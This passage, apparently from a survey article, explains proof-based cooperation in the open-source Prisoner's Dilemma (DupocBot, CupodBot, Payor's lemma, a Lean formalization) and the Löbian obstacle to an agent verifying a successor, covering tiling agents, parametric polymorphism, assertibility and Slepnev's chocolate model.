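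PrudentBot needs a small change because the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. The modified PrudentBot requires only that its opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, where θ is no more than 1 − ε. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the four. These results assume unlimited proof searches. If the searches are limited, it is uncertain whether the result for PrudentBot still holds.

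### Proofs of limited length

*DupocBot*, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with a limit on proof length. DupocBot(k) searches all proofs of up to k characters and cooperates if one of them shows that its opponent cooperates with it. To show that two copies cooperate, Critch needed a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs.

Let S be the proof system, and let □ₙφ mean that S has a proof of φ with at most n characters. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". Critch's theorem concerns the case where S proves

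for all k, □ₘp(k) → p(k), with m = f(k).

If the function f grows fast enough, S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For DupocBot, f(k) = k. DupocBot's code guarantees the conditional, so two copies cooperate once k is large enough.

The proof fits within the limit because S can prove a general statement about all values of k at once, and that general proof has a fixed length. Applying it to one value of k adds little more than the length of k written out, which grows only with its number of digits. S must also be able to verify in relatively few characters that a proof exists. Critch argues that in a well-designed system the length of this verification should be proportional to the length of the proof.

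The result extends to programs with different code and different limits on proof length, provided that each cooperates when it finds a short enough proof that the other will. But the time needed to try every string grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds for any search order, so a program could try the most promising proofs first. They list as an open problem whether a practical DupocBot would run on an ordinary computer.

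Levine lists "internal domination", a condition of Critch's theorem, as something to establish for a specific proof system before using a "repaired cooperation argument" to find the threshold. "Internal domination" most likely refers to the requirement that f grow fast enough. In three steps of the proof, Critch replaces one length limit with another that is larger for all sufficiently large k. These steps take place within S, so S has to prove that the second limit is larger. Critch's statement of the theorem requires only that the second limit be larger, not that S can prove it.

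A contrived example shows that the difference matters. Let f(k) be 0 if some number up to k encodes a proof of a contradiction in S, and k otherwise. If S is consistent, f(k) always equals k, which grows fast enough. Let p(k) state that no number up to k encodes such a proof. S can prove the required conditional by cases. If there is no such number, p(k) is true. If there is one, the limit f(k) is 0, and the conditional holds because no proof has zero characters. The theorem as stated would then let S prove p(k) for all large k, and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel ruled out. On this reading, the repair is to require S to *prove* that f grows fast enough.

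FairBot's cooperation without a length limit does not depend on this condition. For DupocBot, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) removes the doubt for one concrete extension of PA by proving the bounded theorem in Lean, a programming language whose core checks every step of a proof. In this extension, the length of the verification grows at most as a polynomial of degree 16 in the length of the proof, which is slow enough for the theorem to hold. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean code.

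Their theorem proves that a threshold exists but does not give its value, so nobody yet knows whether two DupocBots need a proof-length limit of a thousand characters or a trillion to cooperate. Levine argues that with an explicit bound, designers could work out how much proof search to allow for, rather than knowing only that cooperation is possible.

### Payor's lemma

A result named after James Payor gives another route to cooperation, with a shorter proof:

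If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

Here x can be the statement that all the players cooperate. Assume that PA proves □(□x → x) → x. PA then proves each of the following:

1. x → (□x → x). If x is true, it is true whatever else holds.
2. □x → □(□x → x). By line 1, one can extend any proof of x to a proof of □x → x.
3. □x → x. This combines line 2 with the assumption.
4. □(□x → x). PA has just proved line 3, so it also proves that line 3 is provable.
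5. x. This combines line 4 with the assumption.

The lemma's main attraction is that its proof doesn't need a sentence that refers to itself. The proof also doesn't use the rule □A → □□A, which the proof of Löb's theorem needs. The lemma therefore applies to some reasoners for which "provable" means something weaker, such as "believed", and which may believe a statement without believing that they believe it. The bounded counterpart of that rule was the most laborious part of the Lean project, at about 96,000 lines.

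In exchange, the lemma needs a stronger assumption. This assumption implies □x → x, as line 3 shows, but FairBot's code directly provides only □x → x. To use the lemma, one would instead write programs that cooperate if they can prove the statement "if mutual cooperation is provable, it happens". The assumption then follows from the code for any number of players. Within PA, Löb's theorem implies that such programs cooperate exactly when PA proves mutual cooperation, so they can't be exploited either.

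The first open problem that Critch and colleagues list is to prove Löb's theorem without the usual self-referential sentence. They suggest a proof that refers to itself as a whole, beginning "This proof is a proof of C". Payor's lemma does not solve this problem, because it starts from a stronger assumption.

### The friendlier program that defects

*CupodBot*, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", is the mirror image of DupocBot. CupodBot(k) defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates. If its proof system is sound, it never exploits another program, because it defects only against programs that defect against it. It seems friendlier than DupocBot, which may defect against a cooperator whose code is too hard to analyse.

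Yet Critch and colleagues prove that two CupodBots defect against each other when k is large. The proof is the same as for DupocBot, with defection in place of cooperation. A proof that both CupodBots defect would make both defect, so by the bounded theorem such a proof exists, and both programs find it and defect.

Critch and colleagues caution that if a company or other institution cooperates by default but is ready to defect once it can predict defection, revealing its inner workings may bring about that defection. They suggest that, before doing so, it adopt a policy of cooperating once it can verify that the other side will cooperate.

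Programs that choose randomly can also cooperate by proof. For example, a program might cooperate with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. Two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90 percent for q = 0.95.

Three of their ten open problems are to find the outcome of a particular match, such as DupocBot against CupodBot. Others concern how long the proofs must be, whether a PrudentBot with limited proofs exists, how to extend the approach to a game with three moves, and when a population containing DupocBots will come to reward cooperation that is easy to verify.

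### What the Lean proofs settled

Duclaux and colleagues proved that, at every limit k, DupocBot defects against CupodBot and CupodBot cooperates, so DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets −1. Critch and colleagues had conjectured this result and seen a possible proof, but they noticed a gap in it. The argument was that swapping C and D turns each program into the other, so the two should make opposite moves, and DupocBot must be the one that defects because it is unexploitable. However, swapping the letters in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker.

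Duclaux and colleagues therefore built a proof system that treats the two moves, C and D, alike. It extends PA with an axiom stating that one of C and D is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Swapping C and D throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the symmetry argument works. The argument does not cover a system that fixes C as 0 and D as 1.

They also refuted one of the 2022 examples. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but it defects against every program when k is large. Its rule is misleading if read as ordinary English, because in formal logic "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true whenever DIMCID does not cooperate, whatever the opponent does. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove the condition on which it defects,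 and by the bounded theorem, such a proof exists. DupocBot and DIMCID therefore defect against each other, which settles another of the open problems.

Other matches depend on how hard it is to prove that a search has failed. Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that this can require a proof longer than the search's own limit. AntiBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. So the search fails and AntiBot defects, but no proof of at most k symbols can show that it does.

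DupocBot's reliance on proof can prevent it from cooperating with a harmless opponent. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. When its opponent is DupocBot, the search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. To prove that CupodTrollBot will cooperate, DupocBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that a search through proofs of up to k symbols fails. If no such proof exists, DupocBot defects against a program that cooperates with it.

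Whether such proofs exist depends on an open question in logic. For each n, the system can prove that none of its proofs of up to n symbols reaches a contradiction, but nobody knows whether it can prove this in about n symbols. Of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs that Duclaux and colleagues studied, 69 have proved outcomes and the other nine depend on this question.

PrudentBot runs into the same obstacle. A version with a limit on proof length defects against CooperateBot as intended, but its DefectBot check requires a proof that the opponent's search failed. If such proofs exceed the limit, PrudentBot defects against DupocBot and even against itself; otherwise it cooperates with both. PA+1 solves this problem when proofs can be any length, but Duclaux and colleagues note that the only recourse for the limited version is to raise the limit.

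### Equilibria among eight programs

To see which programs would do well in company, Duclaux and colleagues let players choose from eight, with the same payoffs as in the table used here. Four of them were DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot. The others simulate their opponents:

- TitForTatBot cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot.
- DBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates.
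- OBot cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot cooperates if the opponent defects against DefectBot and cooperates with either CooperateBot or EBot.

Players could also choose at random among the programs. The equilibria fall into three groups.

| Equilibria | Programs used by each player | Chance that both cooperate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | DupocBot, alone or mixed with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot | 1 | 2 |
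| Partial cooperation | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3), EBot (1/6) | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Full defection | DefectBot, alone or with up to one third OBot | 0 | 0 |

DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium. In a mixture of CooperateBot and DupocBot, for example, at least a third must be DupocBot. At exactly a third, DefectBot would get 3 from the CooperateBots and 0 from the DupocBots, for an average of 2, the same as the cooperators. With fewer DupocBots, a player would score higher by switching to DefectBot.

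The researchers then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. All 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations reached full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one, making up between 15 and 100 percent of the final population. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot also survived in 955 of them.

These simulations assume that DupocBot cannot prove the failed searches in its matches with DBot and EBot. Under the opposite assumption, 959 populations reached full cooperation and 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended. Adding two programs, one that defects only against DupocBot and one that defects only against a different opponent, reduced the share reaching cooperation to 97.5 percent. The results therefore don't depend much on these choices, but the simulations ignore the computation DupocBot's searches require, which could be very large in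 practice. Duclaux and colleagues also found that cooperation generally increases with how much the programs know about each other.

### One action in one game

DupocBot cooperates only after proving that the other program returns C when given DupocBot's code. The proof doesn't show what that program does with any other input. A program that cooperates with FairBot and defects against everyone else would pass FairBot's test.

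Barasz and colleagues show how relying on such a proof can go wrong. JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code passes this test but defects against JustBot. The proof is correct, but it covers only how the program plays against FairBot. PrudentBot checks how a program plays against PrudentBot itself and against DefectBot, but not against any other program.

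A successor will act in many situations that its creator cannot list in advance, and its actions are not labeled as good or bad for the creator, just as they are not in a test by simulation. To prove that the successor has the right goal, the creator would need a specification that covers all of the successor's actions and a proof that the successor meets it.

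## Why a reasoner cannot fully vouch for a successor that reasons as it does

Because of Löb's theorem, a creator that acts only on proofs cannot approve a successor that does the same. This holds even if the creator has a complete specification of its goal, the successor's code contains exactly the same specification, and the creator can read all of that code and see that the successor acts only on valid proofs.

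Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) set out the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent in their model has a goal G and takes an action only if it has proved that the action achieves G. The agents know their world so well that a proof amounts to a guarantee. An agent can also switch on another agent that follows the same rule. To do so, it must prove that whatever its successor does will achieve G, but in keeping with the Vingean principle, it does not have to predict what the successor will do.

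### Where the proof breaks off

Let both agents reason in Peano arithmetic (PA), with axioms added to describe their world, and let □ stand for provability in this shared theory. Write D(b) for "the successor takes action b". The creator can get this far:

1. For every action b, D(b) → □(D(b) → G). The successor's code lets it act only on such a proof.
2. If the creator switches the successor on, the successor takes some action. (The 2013 model also lets it do nothing, provided the creator can prove that this is harmless.)
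3. So if the creator switches the successor on, there is an action b that the successor takes and for which □(D(b) → G) holds.

The creator wants to conclude G. For that it needs one more line:

4. For every action b, □(D(b) → G) → (D(b) → G).

This is the reflection principle, "if it is provable, it is true", applied to the successor's proofs. By Löb's theorem, the shared theory proves this principle for a given action only if it already proves D(b) → G. The creator would have to know in advance that each action the successor might choose would achieve the goal, and would then hardly need the successor's reasoning. The proof therefore stops at line 3, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

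The creator has found no fault in the successor, but it cannot prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Learning that the two reason identically does not help, because the creator cannot prove this about its own reasoning either.

The same gap appears with a successor that only proves theorems and never acts. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that must establish A before it may act, and that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The assistant reports that it has proved A. But the report establishes only that A is provable, so the machine has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though the check is certain to succeed. The same problem can arise with the machine's own proofs, because it may find a short proof that a proof of A exists when the proof of A itself is astronomically long.

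An obvious remedy is to let the machine act on a proof that A is provable whenever it could act on a proof of A. This solves the assistant's case, but Weaver gives two cases where it isn't enough. The machine may prove "A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. Or it may need "A(n) holds for every n" but be able to prove only that each A(n) is provable. For example, if A(n) states that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in PA, then PA proves that every A(n) is provable, but it cannot prove that every A(n) is true, because that would prove its own consistency.

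A more generous rule calls an action acceptable if it achieves G or if PA proves that it is acceptable. This rule accepts every action, though it looks like a way to count proofs about proofs to any depth. From the definition, PA proves "if this action is provably acceptable, it is acceptable", and by Löb's theorem it then proves that the action is acceptable. The argument doesn't depend on G, so it applies even to actions that make G impossible.

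### Counting down

Although a theory cannot prove its own soundness, a stronger theory can prove it. Let T₀ be PA. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that T₀ is sound, meaning that for every formula φ(x) and number x, if T₀ proves φ(x), then φ(x) is true. Adding the soundness of T₁ in the same way gives T₂, and adding the soundness of T₂ gives T₃. Since PA is sound, all of these theories are sound too.

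A creator that reasons in T₃ can now complete line 4 for a successor that reasons in T₂. That successor can approve one that reasons in T₁, which can approve one that reasons in T₀. The agent at T₀ can still act, but it cannot approve another agent that uses PA. A creator at level 3 can therefore authorise only three generations. The same limit applies if the successors are one agent's future selves. If the agent reconsiders its code every morning, it can approve a new version of itself for the last time on the third day.

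The reasoning also gets weaker at each step, whereas self-improvement is supposed to strengthen it. The loss affects ordinary mathematical questions as well as questions about proof. In the hydra game, invented by the logicians Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped monster that grows new branches after each cut, in increasing numbers. The player always wins, whatever the strategy. PA can prove this for hydras of any one height, but not for all heights at once. T₁ can, because it proves that PA has a proof for each height and that whatever PA proves is true. So a creator at level 1 can prove a theorem that the successor it approves cannot.

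The creator can make the countdown longer. If the creator uses a theory that asserts the soundness of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on for every finite level, it can start its successor at level one million. But it has to pick some number, and the levels run down from there as before. Starting from a higher infinite level doesn't prevent this, because any descending sequence of such levels is finite.

Even plain PA, which has infinitely many axioms, can prove the soundness of any finite selection of them. A creator that uses all of PA can therefore approve a successor restricted to a finite part of it, but that successor has to restrict its own successor further. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a paper on estimates that stop short of proof, notes a similar result for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. For any finite set of ZFC's axioms, ZFC proves that the set is consistent.

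### A countdown without an end

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for an infinite sequence of theories W₀, W₁, W₂, …, each at least as strong as PA, in which each theory asserts the soundness of the next.

The simple version is inconsistent. All the theories have the same form, so W₀ can prove that raising every index by 1 turns any proof in W₀ into a proof in W₁. W₀ also asserts that W₁ is sound. It therefore proves its own soundness, at least for statements that don't mention the indices, and by Löb's theorem it then proves everything.

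The repair weakens the assertion in each theory Wₙ to the statement that if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Wₙ₊₁ is sound. Checking the condition for any particular n takes a finite calculation. If ZFC is consistent, the check always succeeds, so each theory can use the soundness of the next one. But W₀ cannot prove that the condition holds for every n, so it can no longer raise all the indices at once.

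This version is consistent if ZFC is. Suppose W₀ proved a contradiction. One of its axioms would have to be false, and the only candidates are the conditional assertions. For one of these to be false, its condition must hold and W₁ must prove something false. The same reasoning then applies to W₁, W₂ and all the rest, so every condition must hold, which means that ZFC is consistent. This argument can be formalized in an extension of PA much weaker than ZFC, so if W₀ were inconsistent, that extension would prove that ZFC is consistent. ZFC would then prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent.

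However, W₀ proves something false. If every condition held, W₀ could raise the indices and would then face the obstacle from Löb's theorem. W₀ can prove this, so it proves that some condition fails, which means that ZFC is inconsistent. W₀ is consistent but unsound, like the theory that made a FairBot exploitable.

The procrastination paradox shows how this affects an agent in practice. An agent must press a button once, on any day. On the first day, it reasons that tomorrow's agent will act only if it has proved that its action leads to the button being pressed. Since it also takes tomorrow's theory to be sound, it concludes that the button will be pressed even if it waits today, so it waits. Every later agent reasons the same way, and no agent ever presses the button. According to the post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, the construction known as Marcello's Waterfall, after Herreshoff,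 is subject to this paradox.

The same post describes a modified version, the Consistency Waterfall, in which each theory guarantees only that the next is consistent. That is enough if the goal is that something never happens. If a disaster were going to occur at some step, a theory could prove this by calculating what happens up to that step, so a theory that also proved "no disaster ever occurs" would contradict itself. But no such calculation can show that a button will never be pressed, so a consistent theory can prove that it will be pressed even if it never is. The agent therefore has no justification for waiting, and it also cannot rely on its successor to finish a job.

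### Trust for an unknown number of steps

Benja Fallenstein found a construction in which creator and successor use the same theory and the same rule. Its name is parametric polymorphism. The theory contains a symbol κ for some natural number, about which the agents know nothing further, and one new kind of axiom:

if κ > 0, then □φ → φ⁻,

where φ⁻ is the statement φ with κ replaced by κ − 1. A proof thus counts as showing that its conclusion is true, but for a number one lower.

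These axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the condition "κ > 0" fails, so the axioms are trivially true. If they are true when κ is 5, then everything the theory proves is true when κ is 5, which is all it takes for the axioms to be true when κ is 6. The same step leads from any value of κ to the next.

Now suppose each agent acts only if it can prove that no disaster will happen at the current step or in the κ steps after it, and the creator is considering a successor that will follow the same rule from the next step onwards. If κ is greater than 0, the successor's proof assures the creator of safety at the next step and for κ − 1 steps after that. Together with a check that the handover itself is safe, this covers exactly the steps that the creator's own rule requires. If κ is 0, the creator only has to check the handover. In both cases the creator can approve the successor,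 and the successor can approve another by the same argument, with no loss of strength.

An outside observer can set κ to any number and conclude that the chain of agents is safe for that long, and therefore forever. The agents cannot conclude this, because if they could prove even that κ is greater than 0, they would have the ordinary reflection principle for every statement that doesn't mention κ, and their theory would be inconsistent by Löb's theorem. They therefore base every decision on κ, even though it has no clear meaning for them.

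Parametric polymorphism also avoids the procrastination paradox, as *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* notes. Under the rule used here, an agent can leave the button to its successor only if it proves that someone will press it within κ steps, which it cannot do because κ might be 0. The same restriction would also rule out worthwhile delays.

*A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes how the strongest such repairs lead to inconsistency, while weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination.

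### Assertible instead of true

Weaver's own proposal keeps the agent's theory as strong as it was and replaces "true" with a weaker notion, *assertible*. A statement A is assertible, written ■A, if it has a perfect rational justification. Weaver adds ■ to an arithmetical theory S, along with axioms governing its use. One of them allows the step from A to ■A. Weaver deliberately omits the reverse step, from ■A to A, because as a general principle it would imply that all justifications are sound, including any that relied on the principle itself. The law of excluded middle also does not apply to statements containing ■, so one may not assume that each is either true or false.

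With one more axiom, which states that the theory's own main axioms are assertible, the enlarged theory proves that everything it proves is assertible:

for every sentence A, □A → ■A.

Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because it concerns the step from □A to A. Weaver then adds the box rule, under which ■A permits any action that A permits. The machine can now act on its assistant's report, because the report shows □A, from which the machine derives ■A. The rule also covers the two cases where the simpler remedy failed. In particular, if A(n) is provable for every n, then "A(n) for every n" is assertible.

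Weaver proves that the enlarged theory never makes a false arithmetical statement assertible, provided that S is sound and not merely consistent. If S is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, the enlarged theory proves that "0 = 1" is assertible. Since everything follows from 0 = 1, every statement is then assertible, and the box rule lets the agent do anything. The agent can't tell from inside whether this has happened, so somebody has to choose a sound S for it, just as somebody had to choose PA.

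The box rule solves the problem for an assistant that passes on one result at a time. Weaver acknowledges that approving an agent that acts independently is harder, because the creator must vouch in advance for every judgement the successor will make. One option is to forbid the successor to act, so that it remains an assistant. For successors that do act, Weaver weakens the goal. The first agent has to prove only that its action makes G assertible κ₁ times over, meaning that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on, that G. The second agent must prove this for κ₂ and the third for κ₃, with each number one less than the last.

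The creator can then approve its successor. It knows that the successor's conclusions are assertible, which adds one ■ to the existing κ₂ and makes κ₁. But the κ's still go down by 1 with each successor, and no ordinary number can do that forever, so they have to be "nonstandard" numbers. These cause no contradiction, since any finite stretch of the sequence makes sense if κ₁ is large enough, but they don't correspond to any actual count. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number, and doubts that the problem as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed it has any standard solution.

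### Giving up a premise of the theorem

Another approach is to describe agents to which Löb's theorem does not apply. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) examines logics of knowledge and belief, in which Bφ ("the agent believes φ") replaces □φ. The proof of Löb's theorem works in any such logic if the agent can consider sentences that refer to themselves and its beliefs obey the same three rules as provability. Two of these rules are that the agent believes every theorem of the logic and that, whenever it believes something, it also believes that it believes it (positive introspection).

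Most standard logics of belief assume that the agent never believes a contradiction. This assumption makes B⊥ → ⊥ a theorem, where ⊥ is a contradiction and B means "the agent believes". The agent therefore believes B⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it also believes ⊥, which contradicts the assumption. Ahrenbach shows that four well-known systems become inconsistent in this way once the agent can consider self-referential sentences. They include S5, the most widely used logic of knowledge, and KD45, its counterpart for belief.

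Ahrenbach's two replacement logics drop positive introspection. The stronger one requires that an agent believe φ only if its beliefs leave open that it *knows* φ. The weaker one requires only that the agent's evidence leave this open. In both, an agent may believe something without believing that it believes it. Ahrenbach finds this realistic for human-like reasoners, who ought to be modest about whether their beliefs amount to knowledge.

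Even without Löb's theorem, the two new logics are still inconsistent if they admit self-referential sentences about knowledge, which Ahrenbach insists a logic for human-like agents must do. Both keep the principle that whatever the agent knows is true, and the rule that it knows every theorem. Let L be the sentence "the agent does not know L". If the agent knew L, L would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know L. But that is what L states, so L is a theorem and the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. Richard Montague published a version of this argument in 1963, and it does not use positive introspection. The argument does not apply to the part of each logic that deals only with belief.

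A proof-based creator could not adopt this solution either. PA proves □A → □□A, so an agent that believes exactly what PA proves has positive introspection whether its designer wants it or not. No agent in Ahrenbach's paper builds another, so it also remains to be shown that an agent with modest beliefs could approve a successor.

### Is it the wrong definition of trust?

All of these repairs assume that the creator should prove its successor sound. Rogers (2021) rejects this assumption in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, arguing that the obstacle arises because researchers have defined trusting an agent as formally proving that its conclusions will be true. By this definition, an agent doesn't even trust itself, although it acts on its own conclusions all the time.

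No logic can guarantee that its conclusions are true of the world, because that depends on what its symbols stand for. Rogers gives the example of a chess program that has never been told about castling, which may reason without error and still be wrong about what can happen on the board. Any agent that acts on its reasoning therefore already assumes without proof that its logic fits its surroundings. Rogers calls this assumption a metalogical belief, which the agent should test against experience and revise when it fails. An agent that holds such a belief about a logic L has as much reason to accept anyone else's proof in L as its own. In Rogers's view, this "immediately dissolves the Löbian Obstacle".

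In the discussion that followed, Demski asked what the agent would do differently. If its belief in L becomes an axiom, the result is a stronger theory, L′, which can prove that L is sound but not that L′ is. Rogers had written that such an axiom would make L′ inconsistent. Demski pointed out that this is true of "L together with this axiom is sound" but not of "L is sound", and Rogers accepted the correction. But adding "L is sound" is the same step as going from T₀ to T₁, so each successor must still use a weaker theory than its creator for the creator to fully trust it.

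Rogers answered that the belief should not become an axiom. Creator and successor would both accept only proofs in L, and the belief would matter only when they applied the results to the world. Demski saw two possibilities. If only the successor is limited to L, the creator has made its successor weaker than itself. If the creator is also limited to L, it must still prove in L that switching the successor on is a good idea, and line 4 is still missing. Demski defined trusting an agent as being willing to rely on it for critical tasks. Rogers held that a definition of trust is bad if it implies that an agent cannot trust itself.

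Demski later conceded part of this, calling it "wrong and silly" to have insisted on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable, and noting that the 2013 paper presents Löb's theorem only as an apparent obstacle. The concession seems right, because an agent can use L without a proof that L is sound. A designer who is confident in L can build an agent that accepts any valid proof in L, whatever its source, and that is enough for Weaver's assistant.

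It still doesn't settle when a creator should hand over control. The creator has to decide before the successor has produced any proofs, so a designer who wants to avoid line 4 must write the permission into the creator's rule. Under one such rule, an agent takes an action if there is a proof in L that the action achieves G, or if the action switches on an agent that follows the same rule. If G is to press a button, this rule allows an endless series of agents, each of which only switches on the next. The rule works if G is to avoid a disaster and switching on an agent is harmless in itself, because every agent in the chain is then safe as long as L is sound.

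But in that case the designer has decided which kind of agent to trust, and the creator only checks whether its successor is of that kind. It has no basis for judging a successor with an improved rule or a new method of proof, much as CliqueBot cannot judge a program whose text differs from its own. The obstacle remains for a creator that has to evaluate new forms of reasoning itself.

### Approving one successor at a time

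Löb's theorem prevents a creator from giving blanket approval to an equally strong successor by proving, within the creator's own theory, that everything the successor proves is true. The theorem does not rule out other kinds of approval.

A creator can prove things about a particular successor directly from its code. If the successor controls a lift, for example, the creator may be able to prove that the doors never open between floors. The creator does not infer this from the successor having proved it, so it does not need the reflection principle. This works when the successor's behaviour is simple enough to analyse without retracing its reasoning, which is less likely for more capable successors.

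Alternatively, the successor can hand over its proofs. PA can check any proof it is given, so the difficulty arises only with proofs it has not seen. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that programs able to rewrite themselves should have to supply a proof with each modification, so that one can establish properties of the whole system even though its code keeps changing. Amin thinks the idea is worth revisiting now that software verification and large language models have improved. A reader of Rogers's post similarly suggested wrapping the successor in a verifier and repeating this for each later generation. The creator then never hands over control completely, because the verifier has to keep checking. Somebody also has to find the proofs, and a safe modification is rejected if no proof is known.

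A creator can also stop requiring proof. According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent a reasoner from trusting itself if its conclusions are estimates that later arguments can overturn. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility instead of acting on proofs.

None of these methods gives the successor its goal. The 2013 model assumes that both agents' rules contain the same goal G, and the obstacle arises even though they share it. A creator at level 3 might find that a successor's theory is T₂ and be entirely justified in trusting its proofs, but if the successor's rule contains some other goal H in place of G, it will correctly prove that each of its actions achieves H.

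## Is accepting a successor the same problem as cooperating with another program?

Löb's theorem lets two FairBots cooperate, yet it stops a creator from giving blanket approval to a successor that reasons as it does. In June 2017 Slepnev suggested that the cooperation result might help with the succession problem. The general argument, in *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, comes down to four claims:

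1. An agent that cooperates with another agent needs that agent's actions to serve its own goal, and so does an agent that accepts a successor.
2. In both situations it cannot fully understand the other agent, which is as powerful and complex as itself.
3. Since the difficulty is the same, one procedure should do for both.
4. A good theory of cooperation will therefore double as a theory of stable self-modification, and neither problem can be much easier than the other.

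Slepnev calls a choice "single player" if the agent can work out where each option leads, as when it decides whether to eat some chocolate. In a "multiplayer" choice, the result also depends on what other agents do. Some researchers hoped that self-modification would be a single-player choice. Slepnev expected it to be multiplayer, in which case self-modification and cooperation would be one problem to solve instead of two.

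### A program that is offered chocolate

The argument grew out of a toy model in Slepnev's *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017). A program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether, given the source code of another program Y, it accepts Y as its successor. X is a *winner* if it says yes to chocolate, every program it accepts says yes to chocolate, every program that those programs accept says yes, and so on. Otherwise X is a *loser*. Slepnev gives X an oracle, an imaginary device that always reports correctly whether PA proves a given statement, to keep limits on computing power out of the model.

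The aim is to write a program, X, that wins and also accepts a wide range of successors, including itself. Winning without accepting a successor is easy. Slepnev considered five rules for accepting successors, and the decision theory researcher Wei Dai suggested a sixth. Under all six rules, X accepts chocolate.

| X accepts Y if | Closest strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Does X accept itself? | Is X a winner? |
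|---|---|---|---|
| never | DefectBot | no | yes |
| Y is an exact copy of X | CliqueBot | yes | yes |
| PA proves that Y is a winner | simulating the opponent | no | yes |
| PA proves "if X is a winner, Y is a winner" | FairBot, applied naively | yes | no |
| PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X | FairBot, applied with more care | yes | yes |
| PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that X accepts | none given | yes | yes |

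A program that rejects every successor is safe in the same way as DefectBot, which always defects and so can't be exploited, but it gives up everything a better successor could do. A program that accepts only exact copies of itself uses CliqueBot's method and has the same weakness, because it rejects all successors that differ from it, including better ones.

**Proven winners.** If PA is sound, a program that accepts only proven winners is itself a winner. But it rejects itself. To prove that it wins, PA would have to prove for every Y that

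□(Y is a winner) → Y is a winner.

If Y is a program that refuses chocolate, PA proves that Y is a loser. The line is then equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. Slepnev likens the rule to simulating the opponent. Both methods evaluate the other program from scratch, and both fail when that program is a copy of the program using them. A plain simulator never finishes, while the oracle here immediately returns that there is no proof.

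**If X wins, Y wins.** This rule looks like the natural way to bring in Löb's theorem, and X does accept itself. Unfortunately it accepts everyone else too. Let A be the sentence "X accepts Y". PA can reason as follows:

1. If X is a winner and A is true, Y is a winner. This is part of what "winner" means.
2. So if A is true, then "if X is a winner, Y is a winner" is true.
3. So if A is provable, "if X is a winner, Y is a winner" is provable too.
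4. X accepts Y whenever that conditional is provable. Hence □A → A.
5. By Löb's theorem, A.

The argument doesn't depend on Y, so X also accepts programs that refuse chocolate, which makes X a loser. The conditional "if X is a winner, Y is a winner" is then true only because X isn't a winner. FairBot avoids this problem because it looks for a proof of what its opponent will do, and cooperating with DefectBot would not make DefectBot cooperate. X instead looks for a proof of a conditional that it can make true by losing. DIMCID fails in a similar way and ends up defecting against everybody.

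Slepnev's fix counts the steps a program takes to lose and requires that Y lose no sooner than X. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses, and so on. X accepts Y if PA proves that, for every n, if X cannot lose within n steps, Y cannot either. One commenter objected that Y could run X to completion and then refuse chocolate, which takes longer than anything X does. Slepnev replied that the steps are not computation steps. By the intended count, this Y loses in one step, so X rejects it.

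X cannot lose in one step, because it accepts chocolate. If PA is sound, no program that X accepts can lose in one step either, so X cannot lose in two. Then no program that X accepts can lose in two, so X cannot lose in three, and so on for every number of steps. X therefore wins. It accepts itself, since it cannot lose sooner than itself, and it accepts every proven winner.

The argument that defeated the previous rule does not work against this one. If X accepts Y and cannot lose within n + 1 steps, it follows only that Y cannot lose within n steps, but this rule requires the same number for both X and Y.

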